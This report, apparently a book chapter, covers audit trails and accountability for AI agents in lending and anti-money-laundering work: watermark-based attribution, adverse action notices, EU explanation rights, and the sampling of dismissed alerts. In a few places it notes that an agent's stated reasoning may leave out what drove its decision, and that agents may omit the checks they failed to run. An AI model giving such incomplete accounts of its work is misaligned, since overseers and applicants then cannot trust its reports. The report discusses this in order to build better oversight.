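Sometimes the only record is a letter or report that several agents wrote together. Nian and colleagues describe a way to identify which agent wrote each part. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. The shifts are too small for a reader to notice, but someone who holds the keys can detect them statistically and attribute each part of the finished text to an agent.

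In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. With all the agents' identifiers removed, its accuracy fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%. Other methods scored at most 4.17% under the same conditions, but accuracy at this level is still too low for a lender to discipline anyone based on the results.

The method also has to be in place before the text is written, and the firm needs control over how the model picks its words. A lender that rents a model usually lacks that control. Even then, the method identifies only who wrote each passage, not where the 1,440 came from.

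### Causes and responsibilities

Suppose the lender does have a full trace, and the reviewers agree on every fact. They still have four candidates for blame:

| Party | What it contributed | What its responsibility depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Sent a file that listed one loan twice | Whether it took reasonable care to keep its files accurate |
| First agent | Used the total without querying it | Who built and tested it, and whether they expected it to spot duplicates |
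| Approver | Signed the refusal | What the screen showed, how much time they had, and whether they could say no |
| Lender | Used the agent without a check for duplicates, set the workload and sent the letter | What it owed the applicant and its supervisor |

All four are causes by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the applicant could have had the loan if any one of them had acted differently. The test can't rank them, and choosing the earliest is only a convention. It is useful for debugging, where one wants a single place to start, but acting first is not a legal or moral reason to bear the blame.

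Legal responsibility depends on each party's duties. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. A bureau can meet that duty and still send an incorrect file. The lender has separate duties to the applicant, and it can't meet them by blaming the bureau. If the lender bought the agent from a vendor, it may be able to recover some of its losses under the contract, but the applicant is not part of that dispute.

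An AI agent may have made the decisive error, but it can't be punished or pay compensation, so investigators also have to examine the decisions of the people who chose the model, wrote the prompt, and selected the test cases. Suppose a lender's agent failed to flag inconsistent credit data. The vendor bears some responsibility if it promised that the agent would do this, but if the lender never asked for it, investigators need to look at the lender's role.

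An automated attribution tool would miss the lender's part almost entirely, because it picks from the steps in the run, and the decision to do without a duplicate check isn't one of them. Somebody made that decision months earlier, in a meeting or by default. The only evidence of it is in the records about the system, such as design documents, test results and the approval to go live. A lender that investigates with the trace alone will tend to blame a component or a member of staff, and never management. That benefits the lender, so an outside auditor should ask for the system records as well as the trace.

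### The approver who signs everything

The approver is in the most uncomfortable position of the four, because the log records their name and signature, and Chen and colleagues' rule for software would treat their approval as the decisive step. But a signature shows only that someone pressed a button. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require the firm to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that relies on its approvers needs evidence that they had all three and used them.

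For a single approval, the record should establish at least that:

- the screen showed the credit file itself, or the approver opened it
- the approver had the file open long enough to read it
- the approver had the authority to reject the draft, and a practical way to do so
- the approver knew that checking the credit data was part of the job

If any of these is missing, the approval wasn't a real check on the duplicate, even if the procedure manual calls it one. Having all of them still doesn't prove that it was, because a person can leave a file open for four minutes without reading it. A free-text reason helps a little, until staff start pasting in the same sentence.

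The pattern across many approvals is more informative. Suppose a separate audit finds that 2% of the agent's draft refusals contain an error that is visible in the file, and that a careful reader catches half of them. Such a reader would reject about 1% of drafts. If errors occur independently, the chance that this reader signs 500 drafts in a row without rejecting one is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%

An approver with 500 signatures and no rejections is probably not reading the cases, can't see the errors, or has learned that rejections are unwelcome. The count alone doesn't show which. If all forty approvers in an office have the same record, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the workload than individual carelessness. Approvers who spend 15 seconds on each case are unlikely to find errors.

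The most direct way to test whether approvers catch errors is to plant some. The lender can mix 20 invented applications with duplicated debts into the queue, tell staff in general terms that it does this, and make sure no letters go out. An approver who catches 18 is a real check on that kind of mistake, but if the approver catches only two, human approval adds very little protection for applicants against it.

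It should act on that result before the next complaint, but retraining may not be the best remedy. Looking for repeated account numbers is tedious, and a few lines of ordinary code do it much better than people. If that check ran before step 3, the approver could spend the time on things code can't judge, such as an applicant's note explaining that the car loan sometimes appears twice.

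## Credit decisions: from the record to the reasons owed to the applicant

Suppose the letter-writing agent in the loan case tells the applicant that the lender refused the loan because of "insufficient income". The trace records a different reason, a debt ratio of 45%, which is above the 43% limit. The stored credit file shows that the 45% figure was wrong. The applicant has only the letter, and what else they can demand depends on where they live.

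### The adverse action notice

An American lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) creates this duty, and Regulation B sets out the details in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. If it only explains how to get them, the applicant has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

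The lender must give its principal reasons, not just state that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply state "length of residence".

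The source of the reasons depends on how the lender decides:

| How the lender decides | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring system | The factors in the score |
| A person's judgement | The factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed |
| Scoring, then judgement | The stage that the applicant failed, or both stages if the score was inconclusive |
| Automatic refusal because of one factor | That factor |

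None of these rows was written for an agent. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgement, so an agent that weighs a whole file probably belongs in the second row. But that row refers to a person, and the person in the loan case may have seen only two percentages and the word "refuse". The 43% limit is easier to explain because it works like an automatic refusal, so the lender only has to name the debt ratio as the reason.

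### Why "insufficient income" is the wrong reason

The accurate reason is that the lender calculated the applicant's debt payments as too high for their income. The lender used the income of 3,200 in that calculation but had no rule about income on its own, so "insufficient income" is close but inaccurate. Under Regulation B's notes on its sample forms, a lender doesn't meet its duty by ticking the closest reason on the form if that wasn't the actual reason.

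The wrong reason can also lead the applicant to try to solve the wrong problem. With debt payments of 1,440, they would need an income of 1,440 / 0.43, or about 3,349, to meet the limit. They might take on extra work to earn another 149 a month when deleting a duplicate would have been enough.

Even a letter with the right reason would not mention the duplicate. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factors it considered, and it did consider monthly debt payments of 1,440. "Debt payments too high for income" would therefore be accurate even though the decision was mistaken, and the notice would probably be lawful. The lender could make the notice much more useful by adding one sentence with the figures: "We counted monthly debt payments of 1,440 and a monthly income of 3,200." An applicant who pays 1,200 would see at once that the debt figure was wrong.

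The lender can prevent the mismatch by having ordinary code copy the reason from the rule that the application failed, and leaving the rest of the letter to the second agent. This is harder when several agents contribute to a decision. Guda and colleagues found that none of the agent frameworks in their consumer credit project could produce the evidence for an adverse action notice without extra software. They had to record the messages between agents to establish which document supplied which factor.

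### Correcting the credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also helps the applicant find the duplicate. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681m, a lender that refuses credit even partly because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that they can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score. These disclosures don't replace the reasons required by Regulation B, because saying that a credit report was used doesn't explain what in the report mattered.

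The free copy contains what is in the file when the applicant asks. If the duplicate is still there, the applicant will see account 4471 twice. If the bureau has already removed it, only the lender's stored copy can explain the refusal, and neither American law gives the applicant a right to that copy outside a lawsuit.

If the duplicate is still in the file, the applicant can dispute it. The U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what happens next:

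1. The bureau has five business days to tell the company that reported the car loan about the dispute.
2. The bureau investigates free of charge and finishes within 30 days, or 45 if the applicant sends more information along the way.
3. It corrects or deletes anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.
4. Within another five business days, it sends the applicant the result and a revised report.
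5. If the applicant asks, it tells any lender that received the faulty report in the previous six months.

Applicants can easily miss the fifth step. Someone who was refused in January and discovers the duplicate in September is too late to have the bureau notify the first lender. Even a lender that learns of the correction has no duty under this procedure to reconsider the loan, so the applicant has to ask it to or apply again.

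### Two withdrawn circulars and one surviving duty

The CFPB used to publish its reading of how these rules apply to algorithms. Its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) explained that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by pointing to the complexity of its technology. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession and the lender writes "insufficient projected income". The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, even if the lender believed the profession signalled low future earnings.

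The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, so an American lender should not cite them as current policy. However, the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, and the sentence about factors "actually considered or scored" is in the regulation's commentary. Guda and colleagues point out that the CFPB's 2026 amendments left the duty to give accurate reasons unchanged. The lender in the loan case would therefore still be wrong to write "insufficient income".

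### Which records Regulation B protects

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, the lender must keep the application and the credit file for 25 months, along with a copy of the notice, the statement of reasons, and any written complaint from the applicant that alleges a violation of the law. With these records and the trace, a reviewer can compare the reason in the letter with the reason in the assessment. If the lender learns that an enforcement agency is investigating it, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the Act, it must keep the records until the matter ends.

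The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* allows a lender that decides mechanically, using only the items entered into a computer, to keep just those items. This exception doesn't cover an agent that reads the whole application and credit file. Relying on it here would also be a mistake, because the lender would keep the total but not the duplicate.

The twenty-five-month retention minimum is also shorter than the five years an applicant has to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender could therefore lawfully delete evidence that either side would need in a lawsuit. A lender that expects to defend its decisions has a reason to keep the trace of a refusal longer, where privacy law allows.

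### Access and explanation in the EU

An applicant in the EU can see more of the lender's own record. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a firm holds about them, usually within a month, along with any available information about where it came from. In the loan case, this includes the stored credit file, which lists account 4471 twice, and probably what the agent wrote about the applicant. The applicant can then use Article 16 to have the wrong total corrected.

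Article 22 adds protection against decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene. Whichever ground the lender relies on, Article 15 entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

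In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one company produces a credit score and another refuses the loan. A rejected loan applicant had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from the lender, and the agency would not have to give one.

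The ruling matters for a lender whose staff approve an agent's drafts. It concerned two companies, so applying it to an agent and an employee of the same lender extends it, but the reasoning fits. If an approver appears from the log to sign drafts without reading them, the lender will find it hard to argue that a person made those decisions. If a vendor's agent supplied the draft, the vendor might also have to answer the applicant's questions.

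The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned how much a company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

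A raw trace would therefore be a poor answer to the applicant in the loan case, even though it contains everything. A better answer would be: "With your income of 3,200, you would have met our limit if your monthly debt payments had been 1,376 or less. We counted 1,440, including two car loan payments of 240." The lender can calculate the 1,376 from its own rule (0.43 × 3,200). If it considers part of its method a trade secret, it must still show that material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

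Two newer laws also cover decisions that a person helped make. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, so for consumer loans the directive will often apply instead.

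| EU law | What the applicant can get | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of their data | The stored credit file |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic of a fully automated decision, and usually human review | The 43% rule, and how close they came to meeting it |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation and a review, even if a person took part | The same, whatever the approver did |
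| AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the high-risk system and the main elements of the decision | Which steps the agent carried out and which the approver did |

The start date of Article 86 is debatable. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. However, it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness assessment, and the article that gives that list its effect is in the postponed chapter. A lender could therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2, 2027. That argument would help the lender little with a consumer loan, because the directive already applies.

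The Act exempts some preparatory tasks from its high-risk category, but the exemption doesn't cover most credit agents, even those that only prepare the file for a person. Systems that profile people are not exempt, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation.

### Inputs and steps without weights

In the loan case, a fixed rule made the reason easy to find. Suppose the lender instead gives the agent the whole file and asks it to approve or refuse the loan. The trace would contain everything the agent read and wrote, but not how much each item affected the decision. The agent might write that it refused because of the debt ratio, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. So the lender would know which factors the agent had seen but could not show which was the principal one.

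Scoring models solve much of this problem. In an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120, the applicant might score as follows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Income | 28 | 30 | 2 |
| Payment history | 35 | 36 | 1 |
| Total | 95 | 120 | 25 |

Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may use this comparison, which puts the debt ratio first, to choose reasons. It may also compare the applicant's scores with the average for all applicants, which can give a different order. If all applicants averaged 34 points for the debt ratio and 46 for length of residence, the shortfalls would be 22 and 26, and residence would come first. Even with exact weights, the lender has to choose a method, and it should record which one it used.

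When an agent decides for itself, the lender can only estimate how much each factor counted, by changing one input at a time and rerunning the case. This can fail when there are two reasons to refuse, each sufficient alone. Suppose the applicant has both a high debt ratio and a recent missed payment. Removing either problem still ends in refusal, so a lender that tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered, when both belong in the notice. The lender has to test combinations too, and their number grows quickly with the number of inputs.

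| Design | What the lender can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collects data, fixed rule decides | The exact rule the applicant failed | Ignores anything outside the rule |
| Agent collects data, scoring model decides | The points for each factor | The order of reasons depends on the method |
| Agent decides | The inputs, the steps and the agent's own explanation | The lender has to estimate what mattered |

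The first two designs are much better for applicants who want to know why a lender refused them. They don't protect against bad data, since the duplicate would distort both the rule and the score. A rigid rule also can't take account of an applicant's explanatory note, so the agent would have to flag the note for a staff member, who would record a decision and a reason. According to the FSB, banks already use AI more cautiously in core decisions about customers than in internal operations, partly because AI is hard to explain. The FSB suggests choosing more explainable AI where feasible, or adding other controls.

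### Why one trace cannot reveal discrimination

Suppose two people apply to the lender, each with a debt ratio of 44%. The agent asks one of them for a recent payslip, finds a pay rise and recommends approval. It refuses the other without asking for anything. Each trace looks reasonable on its own, because the agent was allowed either to ask for a payslip or to apply the limit. The problem appears only if the agent regularly asks applicants from one group for payslips and not those from another.

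To check, the lender needs comparable records of many applicants. Suppose it finds 400 applications with ratios just above the limit, 200 from men and 200 from women. The agent asked 60 of the men (30%) and 30 of the women (15%) for a payslip. If the agent treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 3,000 comparisons. With 20 men and 20 women, the same percentages would mean six requests against three, a gap that chance could easily produce.

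The lender still has to rule out ordinary explanations. Perhaps more of the men had recently changed jobs, which is a good reason to ask for a payslip. The lender can check this only if the log has a field for recent job changes, or if somebody reads all 400 files. If it kept complete records only for refusals to save space, it would lack the full traces of approvals that it also needs for the comparison.

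Guda and colleagues describe a similar fault that didn't involve discrimination. Their agents were still retrieving an outdated policy, so they put some customers through checks that the current policy no longer required. Any one of those checks could look like ordinary caution. An internal audit found the problem.

American lenders often don't know an applicant's race or sex. Regulation B requires them to collect this information for many home loans but generally forbids them to ask for it when someone applies for other kinds of credit. Where the information is missing, analysts have to guess sex from first names and race from surnames and addresses. Some of these guesses are wrong, which makes real differences between groups harder to detect.

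The lender can also rerun stored applications with only the name changed, as it can with the postcode. This test doesn't require guesses about real applicants, but it wouldn't cover what staff do afterwards. If the test counts as a self-test under Regulation B, the lender has to keep records of the method, the results and any corrective action for 25 months.

### The Apple Card inquiry

New York's Department of Financial Services showed what regulators can do with this kind of data when it investigated the Apple Card. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar gaps, and many people suspected that the algorithm discriminated against women. The department investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and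 published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021.

The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. For the people who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share their finances can still have very different credit histories.

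The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. An investigator could find the reasons for the decisions in the records, but the customers had not received explanations that satisfied them, and some assumed the worst. One couple's case would not have justified a general conclusion even if the bank's answer had been more embarrassing.

The inquiry examined a system that used numerical factors, which analysts can compare across hundreds of thousands of people. If an agent wrote a paragraph about each applicant instead, its reasons would be much harder to compare. The lender should therefore have the agent record its main factors in fixed fields as well as in prose.

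### Unequal effects and the 2026 rule change

Lenders can also harm one group with a rule they apply to everyone equally. If duplicated loans were more common in the credit files of one ethnic group, the 43% limit would wrongly exclude more of its members, even though nobody had considered ethnicity. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and for decades Regulation B recognised it as a form of discrimination unless the lender had a good business reason.

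The CFPB removed this test from Regulation B in a rule of April 22, 2026, which states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, according to the bureau's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21. In a separate rule of May 1, the CFPB dropped the reasons for refusals from the data it collects on small-business loans, so outsiders will have less to compare.

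Treating people differently because of their sex or race is still illegal, so the payslip comparison matters as much as before. The law on unequal effects is less settled. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Their suit is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

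Federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate-impact cases for now. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing these claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But states can have their own rules. New Jersey adopted one, and mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services offered to the public.

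In response to the federal rule, a lender could stop comparing groups and keep only the records Regulation B requires. This would be risky because the 25-month retention period for an application refused in August 2026 ends in September 2028, and the courts may still be considering the rule then.

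## Monitoring decisions: accounting for alerts that were dismissed

A refused applicant can complain, which may lead the lender to find its mistake. But when a bank wrongly lets a money launderer's payment through, the customer has good reason not to report it.

Banks run software that raises an alert when a transaction looks unusual. An analyst, or now an agent, then dismisses the alert, keeps watching the customer or escalates the case to an investigator, who may report it to the authorities. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes monitoring systems that produce many alerts, few of which lead to a report. An agent that dismisses harmless alerts saves a lot of work, but nobody normally looks at a dismissed alert again.

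Fraud is a partial exception, because the owner of a stolen card will usually notice the missing money. With money laundering, the bank may hear nothing until the police call years later, if they ever do. It therefore has to find wrongly dismissed alerts itself, by recording every dismissal and rechecking some of them.

### What a dismissal record must hold

In a hypothetical case, a small furniture importer triggers an alert when it receives 48,000 from a company it has never dealt with and sends 46,500 abroad the next morning. The agent reads the importer's profile and recent payments, then tries to check the company register but gets no response. It dismisses the alert because the amounts fit the importer's usual orders. The register would have shown that the importer had changed owners three weeks earlier.

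That lookup mattered because the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) tells firms to use company registers to detect changes of ownership, which may trigger a review of the customer. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports this instruction, which is in the final guidelines on monitoring customers that AMLA published on December 2.

| Field | Entry for this alert |
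|---|---|
| Trigger | Rule 118, version 6: most of an incoming payment leaves within 24 hours |
| Evidence consulted | Customer profile, last updated in March; 90 days of payments; one earlier alert, dismissed |
| Evidence unavailable | Company register: two attempts, both timed out |
| Evidence against dismissal | New counterparty; no invoice on file |
| Reason | Amounts fit the importer's usual orders |
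| Versions | Agent 2.4; dismissal policy 9 |
| Reviewer | None; the agent closed the alert automatically |

Without the third row, this would look like the record of a careful review. The harness should fill in that row from the tools' error messages, because an agent may not mention what it failed to check. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes an investigation agent instructed to cite data from its tools and highlight missing information. This instruction is useful, but the agent may not follow it.

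The row should also list sources that the agent never tried, because an agent may decide for itself when to stop looking. In *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing stolen funds across blockchains, the agent chooses each query based on the previous results, and the investigation ends when it submits a valid answer without requesting another query. The bank can list the required sources for each type of alert and use ordinary code to record which ones the agent skipped.

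If the agent treats the dismissal of an earlier alert as a sign that the customer is harmless, one mistake can lead to several more. The record should therefore show whether a person ever checked that dismissal.

Torres and colleagues built a system that separates supporting evidence for a decision from contradictory or missing evidence. It also changes a fact, for example by removing a link to a risky counterparty, and checks whether the decision and its explanation change sensibly. On synthetic data, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations, 0.88 for claims that the evidence supported, and 0.76 for its responses to changed facts.

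The system's F1 score for escalations was only 0.62. F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of alerts needing escalation that the system caught. If the two shares were equal, the system would have missed 38% of the alerts that needed escalation, so a dismissal with good citations can easily be wrong.

### How many dismissals to recheck

Suppose the bank's agent handles 10,000 alerts a month and dismisses 9,200 of them. If 0.5% of the dismissals are wrong, the bank has missed 46 cases. It doesn't know this, so it rechecks a random sample of *n* dismissals. The chance that the sample contains no wrong ones is about

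0.995^*n*

If the bank samples 200 dismissed alerts, it has a 37% chance each month of finding no missed cases. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it needs a sample of about 600.

| Sample | Chance of finding none of the 46 | Average number found | Missed cases that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37% | 1 | Up to about 137 |
| 600 | 5% | 3 | Up to about 46 |
| 1,200 | 0.2% | 6 | Up to about 23 |

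The last column uses 95% confidence. A bank that reports "we checked 200 and found no errors" could still be missing well over a hundred cases a month.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong dismissal. A reviewer who catches only half would need a sample of about 1,200 for the same 95% chance. The reviewer also has to look for evidence beyond the trace. Someone who reads only what the agent read about the importer might well agree with the agent, but a new search of the register would reveal the new owner. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for a reviewer, because replays of synthetic alerts measure an agent's consistency rather than its accuracy.

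Even a sample of 600 will typically find only three of the 46 cases. The bank must then work out what those three have in common, which is much easier if the records have fixed fields. Suppose the register was unavailable in all three. The bank searches for other records with that entry and finds 300 dismissals in total, 30 of them wrong. If it had sampled this group separately from the start, 30 rechecks would have given it a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

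The bank still needs the random sample, because the other 16 missed cases have causes that nobody has thought of yet.

### An agent that writes the fraud rules

A sample of dismissed alerts will not include payments that never raised an alert. This matters for a bank in one of the FSB's case studies, where an agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. Fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

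According to the FSB, the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This comparison can't show how much of the fall the agent caused.

For each rule, the bank would need to record:

- the transactions in which the agent saw the pattern
- the exact rule it proposed and any changes the analysts made
- a test on past payments, showing how many the rule would have flagged and how many of those were fraudulent
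- who approved it, what they saw and when it took effect
- proposals that the analysts rejected, and rules that they withdrew

If a rule is too strict, customers will complain about blocked cards. A change that makes a rule too lenient is harder to notice because it reduces the number of alerts, which looks like an improvement. The bank could keep the old version of a rule running in the background for a month and record what it would have flagged. Analysts could then recheck a sample of the payments that only the old version flagged.

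Under AMLA's June draft of its monitoring guidelines, firms that materially change their monitoring logic should similarly follow a documented process for validating the change and moving to the new version, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

### Early warnings about small-business loans

Another FSB case study concerns a large regional bank that uses machine learning to find small businesses whose cash flow is getting worse. In 2022 the bank identified over 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before the businesses had trouble with repayments. It contacted businesses at risk and discussed solutions such as a new repayment schedule. Over 80% of the borrowers it identified avoided default.

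This bank can calculate how many cases it missed, because the borrowers it overlooked eventually stop paying. To do so, it has to keep every borrower's dated scores, including those that raised no alert, along with the cash-flow data and alert threshold used for each score. If each new score overwrites the last, nobody can later tell whether the model failed to raise an alert or whether an employee or agent dismissed one.

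The 80% figure is harder to interpret. If 800 of 1,000 flagged businesses avoided default, the bank's help might have saved most of them, or most might never have been in danger. To find out, the bank would need to record whom it contacted, what it offered and what each business accepted, and compare the results with those of similar businesses that it flagged but did not contact. It should also record the reason for any change to a borrower's credit, because a healthy business that loses its overdraft after a false alarm will want an explanation.

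### The duty to record a decision not to report

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require banks to record their assessments of possibly suspicious activity. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) gives July 10, 2027 as the date the new regime begins. Under Article 77, the record must include the information and circumstances the bank considered and the result, whether or not the bank filed a report. Article 77 doesn't mention alerts, so a bank might argue that a quick dismissal is not yet an assessment. That argument looks weak if the agent compared the transaction with what the bank knew about the customer.

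The bank must keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends. If an agent dismisses an alert in 2028 and the customer leaves in 2040, the bank must keep the record until 2045 and then delete the personal data, unless another law or an authority requires the bank to keep them longer.

Article 77 also forbids redacting these records. A filter that replaces names with codes before storage would therefore be a problem unless the bank also kept the original. The bank may store references instead of copies, but only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A link to the live company register would not meet these conditions if the register went offline or changed its entry.

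American banks don't have to document a decision not to report suspicious activity, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and the banking regulators. If a bank chooses to document the decision, a "short, concise statement" will usually be enough, though a complex case may call for more. The 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't add a documentation requirement for AI agents, because it excludes them.

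An American bank may still want the full trace because of the filing deadline. It generally has 30 days to report after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Suppose an agent reads those facts on March 3 and dismisses the alert, and a reviewer spots the mistake in June. A regulator could argue that the bank detected the facts in March. The trace would show what the agent had read by that date, which could help either the bank or the regulator.

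### When an agent may close an alert by itself

The EU regulation requires meaningful human intervention in certain decisions that involve AI, such as refusing or ending a customer relationship. Dismissing an alert is not one of these decisions, but a person must be involved if the dismissal leads the bank to reduce its checks on that customer.

According to CMS, AMLA's June draft allowed automatic closure only where automated analysis had found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity or other significant risk. Banks should check the wording of the final guidelines. The draft's condition is somewhat circular, since the agent closing the alert may also have done the analysis. In the importer's case, the agent found nothing suspicious because it had no data from the register. A simple rule in ordinary code that blocked automatic closure while a required source was unavailable would have sent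 the alert to a person.

Some of the evidence may come from a supplier that won't explain how it was produced. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) asks AMLA what counts as "sufficient information" about proprietary tools and argues that firms shouldn't need the source code or training data. That is reasonable, but the bank should at least record the tool's version, output and known limitations.

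### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The AI Act's high-risk category for credit assessment has an exception for fraud detection. According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2026) summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exception covers only systems whose main intended purpose is detecting fraud, and anti-money-laundering checks don't qualify. A lender's credit agent therefore stays in the high-risk class even if it also looks for forged payslips.

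Anti-money-laundering systems usually don't need the exception, because they don't assess creditworthiness. The logging duty in Article 12 therefore probably doesn't apply to an agent that only reviews alerts, whether for fraud or money laundering. For money laundering, the duty to keep a record comes from the anti-money-laundering regulation instead.

It is less clear whether early-warning systems are covered. The credit category applies only to natural persons, so a system that monitors only limited companies falls outside it. One that also monitors sole traders might fall within it if the bank uses it to judge whether they can repay. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that the Act has no equivalent exception for pricing life and health insurance. The Commission's draft dates from May 19 and, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains,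 will not be binding even in its final form.

### What a customer with a frozen account can learn

Suppose an analyst reopens the importer's alert and the bank holds the importer's next payment. Under Article 71 of the anti-money-laundering regulation, the bank must not carry out a payment it suspects until it has reported the suspicion and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it receives no instruction to the contrary within three working days of the report, it may carry out the payment after assessing the risk.

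The importer can't find out about any of this. Article 73 forbids the bank from telling a customer that it has assessed their transactions, that it has sent or will send a report, or that an analysis is under way. American law also forbids banks from telling customers about suspicious activity reports.

| The importer asks | The bank can answer |
|---|---|
| Has my payment gone out? | Yes or no |
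| Do you need anything from me? | Yes, such as an invoice or proof of who owns the company |
| Why did your AI system recommend closing my account? | An explanation, which the importer may challenge, but nothing about a report |
| Did you report me? | Neither yes nor no |

The secrecy is useful because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money. But an honest importer can't correct a mistake in an assessment it doesn't know about, whereas the applicant in the loan case could at least ask for the credit file.

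A bank can also hold a transaction for a more ordinary reason that it can explain openly, such as missing customer documents. The Electronic Money Association complained that AMLA's draft set no limit on how long a firm could suspend transactions for this reason. The bank should record why each hold was placed and when it began and ended, so that a supervisor can check whether the bank was in fact waiting for documents.

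Supervisors may read the assessments that are withheld from customers, which makes them the main outside check. The bank's agent that answers customers should have no access to these records, since it could repeat them. Article 73 also covers disclosure to third parties, so a bank should take legal advice before letting a software vendor store readable traces.

### Full records and the cost of reading them

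American banks had complained about the work of documenting decisions not to report suspicious activity before officials confirmed that no rule requires them to do so. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes a Treasury official, John Hurley, on the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions. A press release from FinCEN (2025) quotes him as wanting to focus compliance work on the most significant threats.

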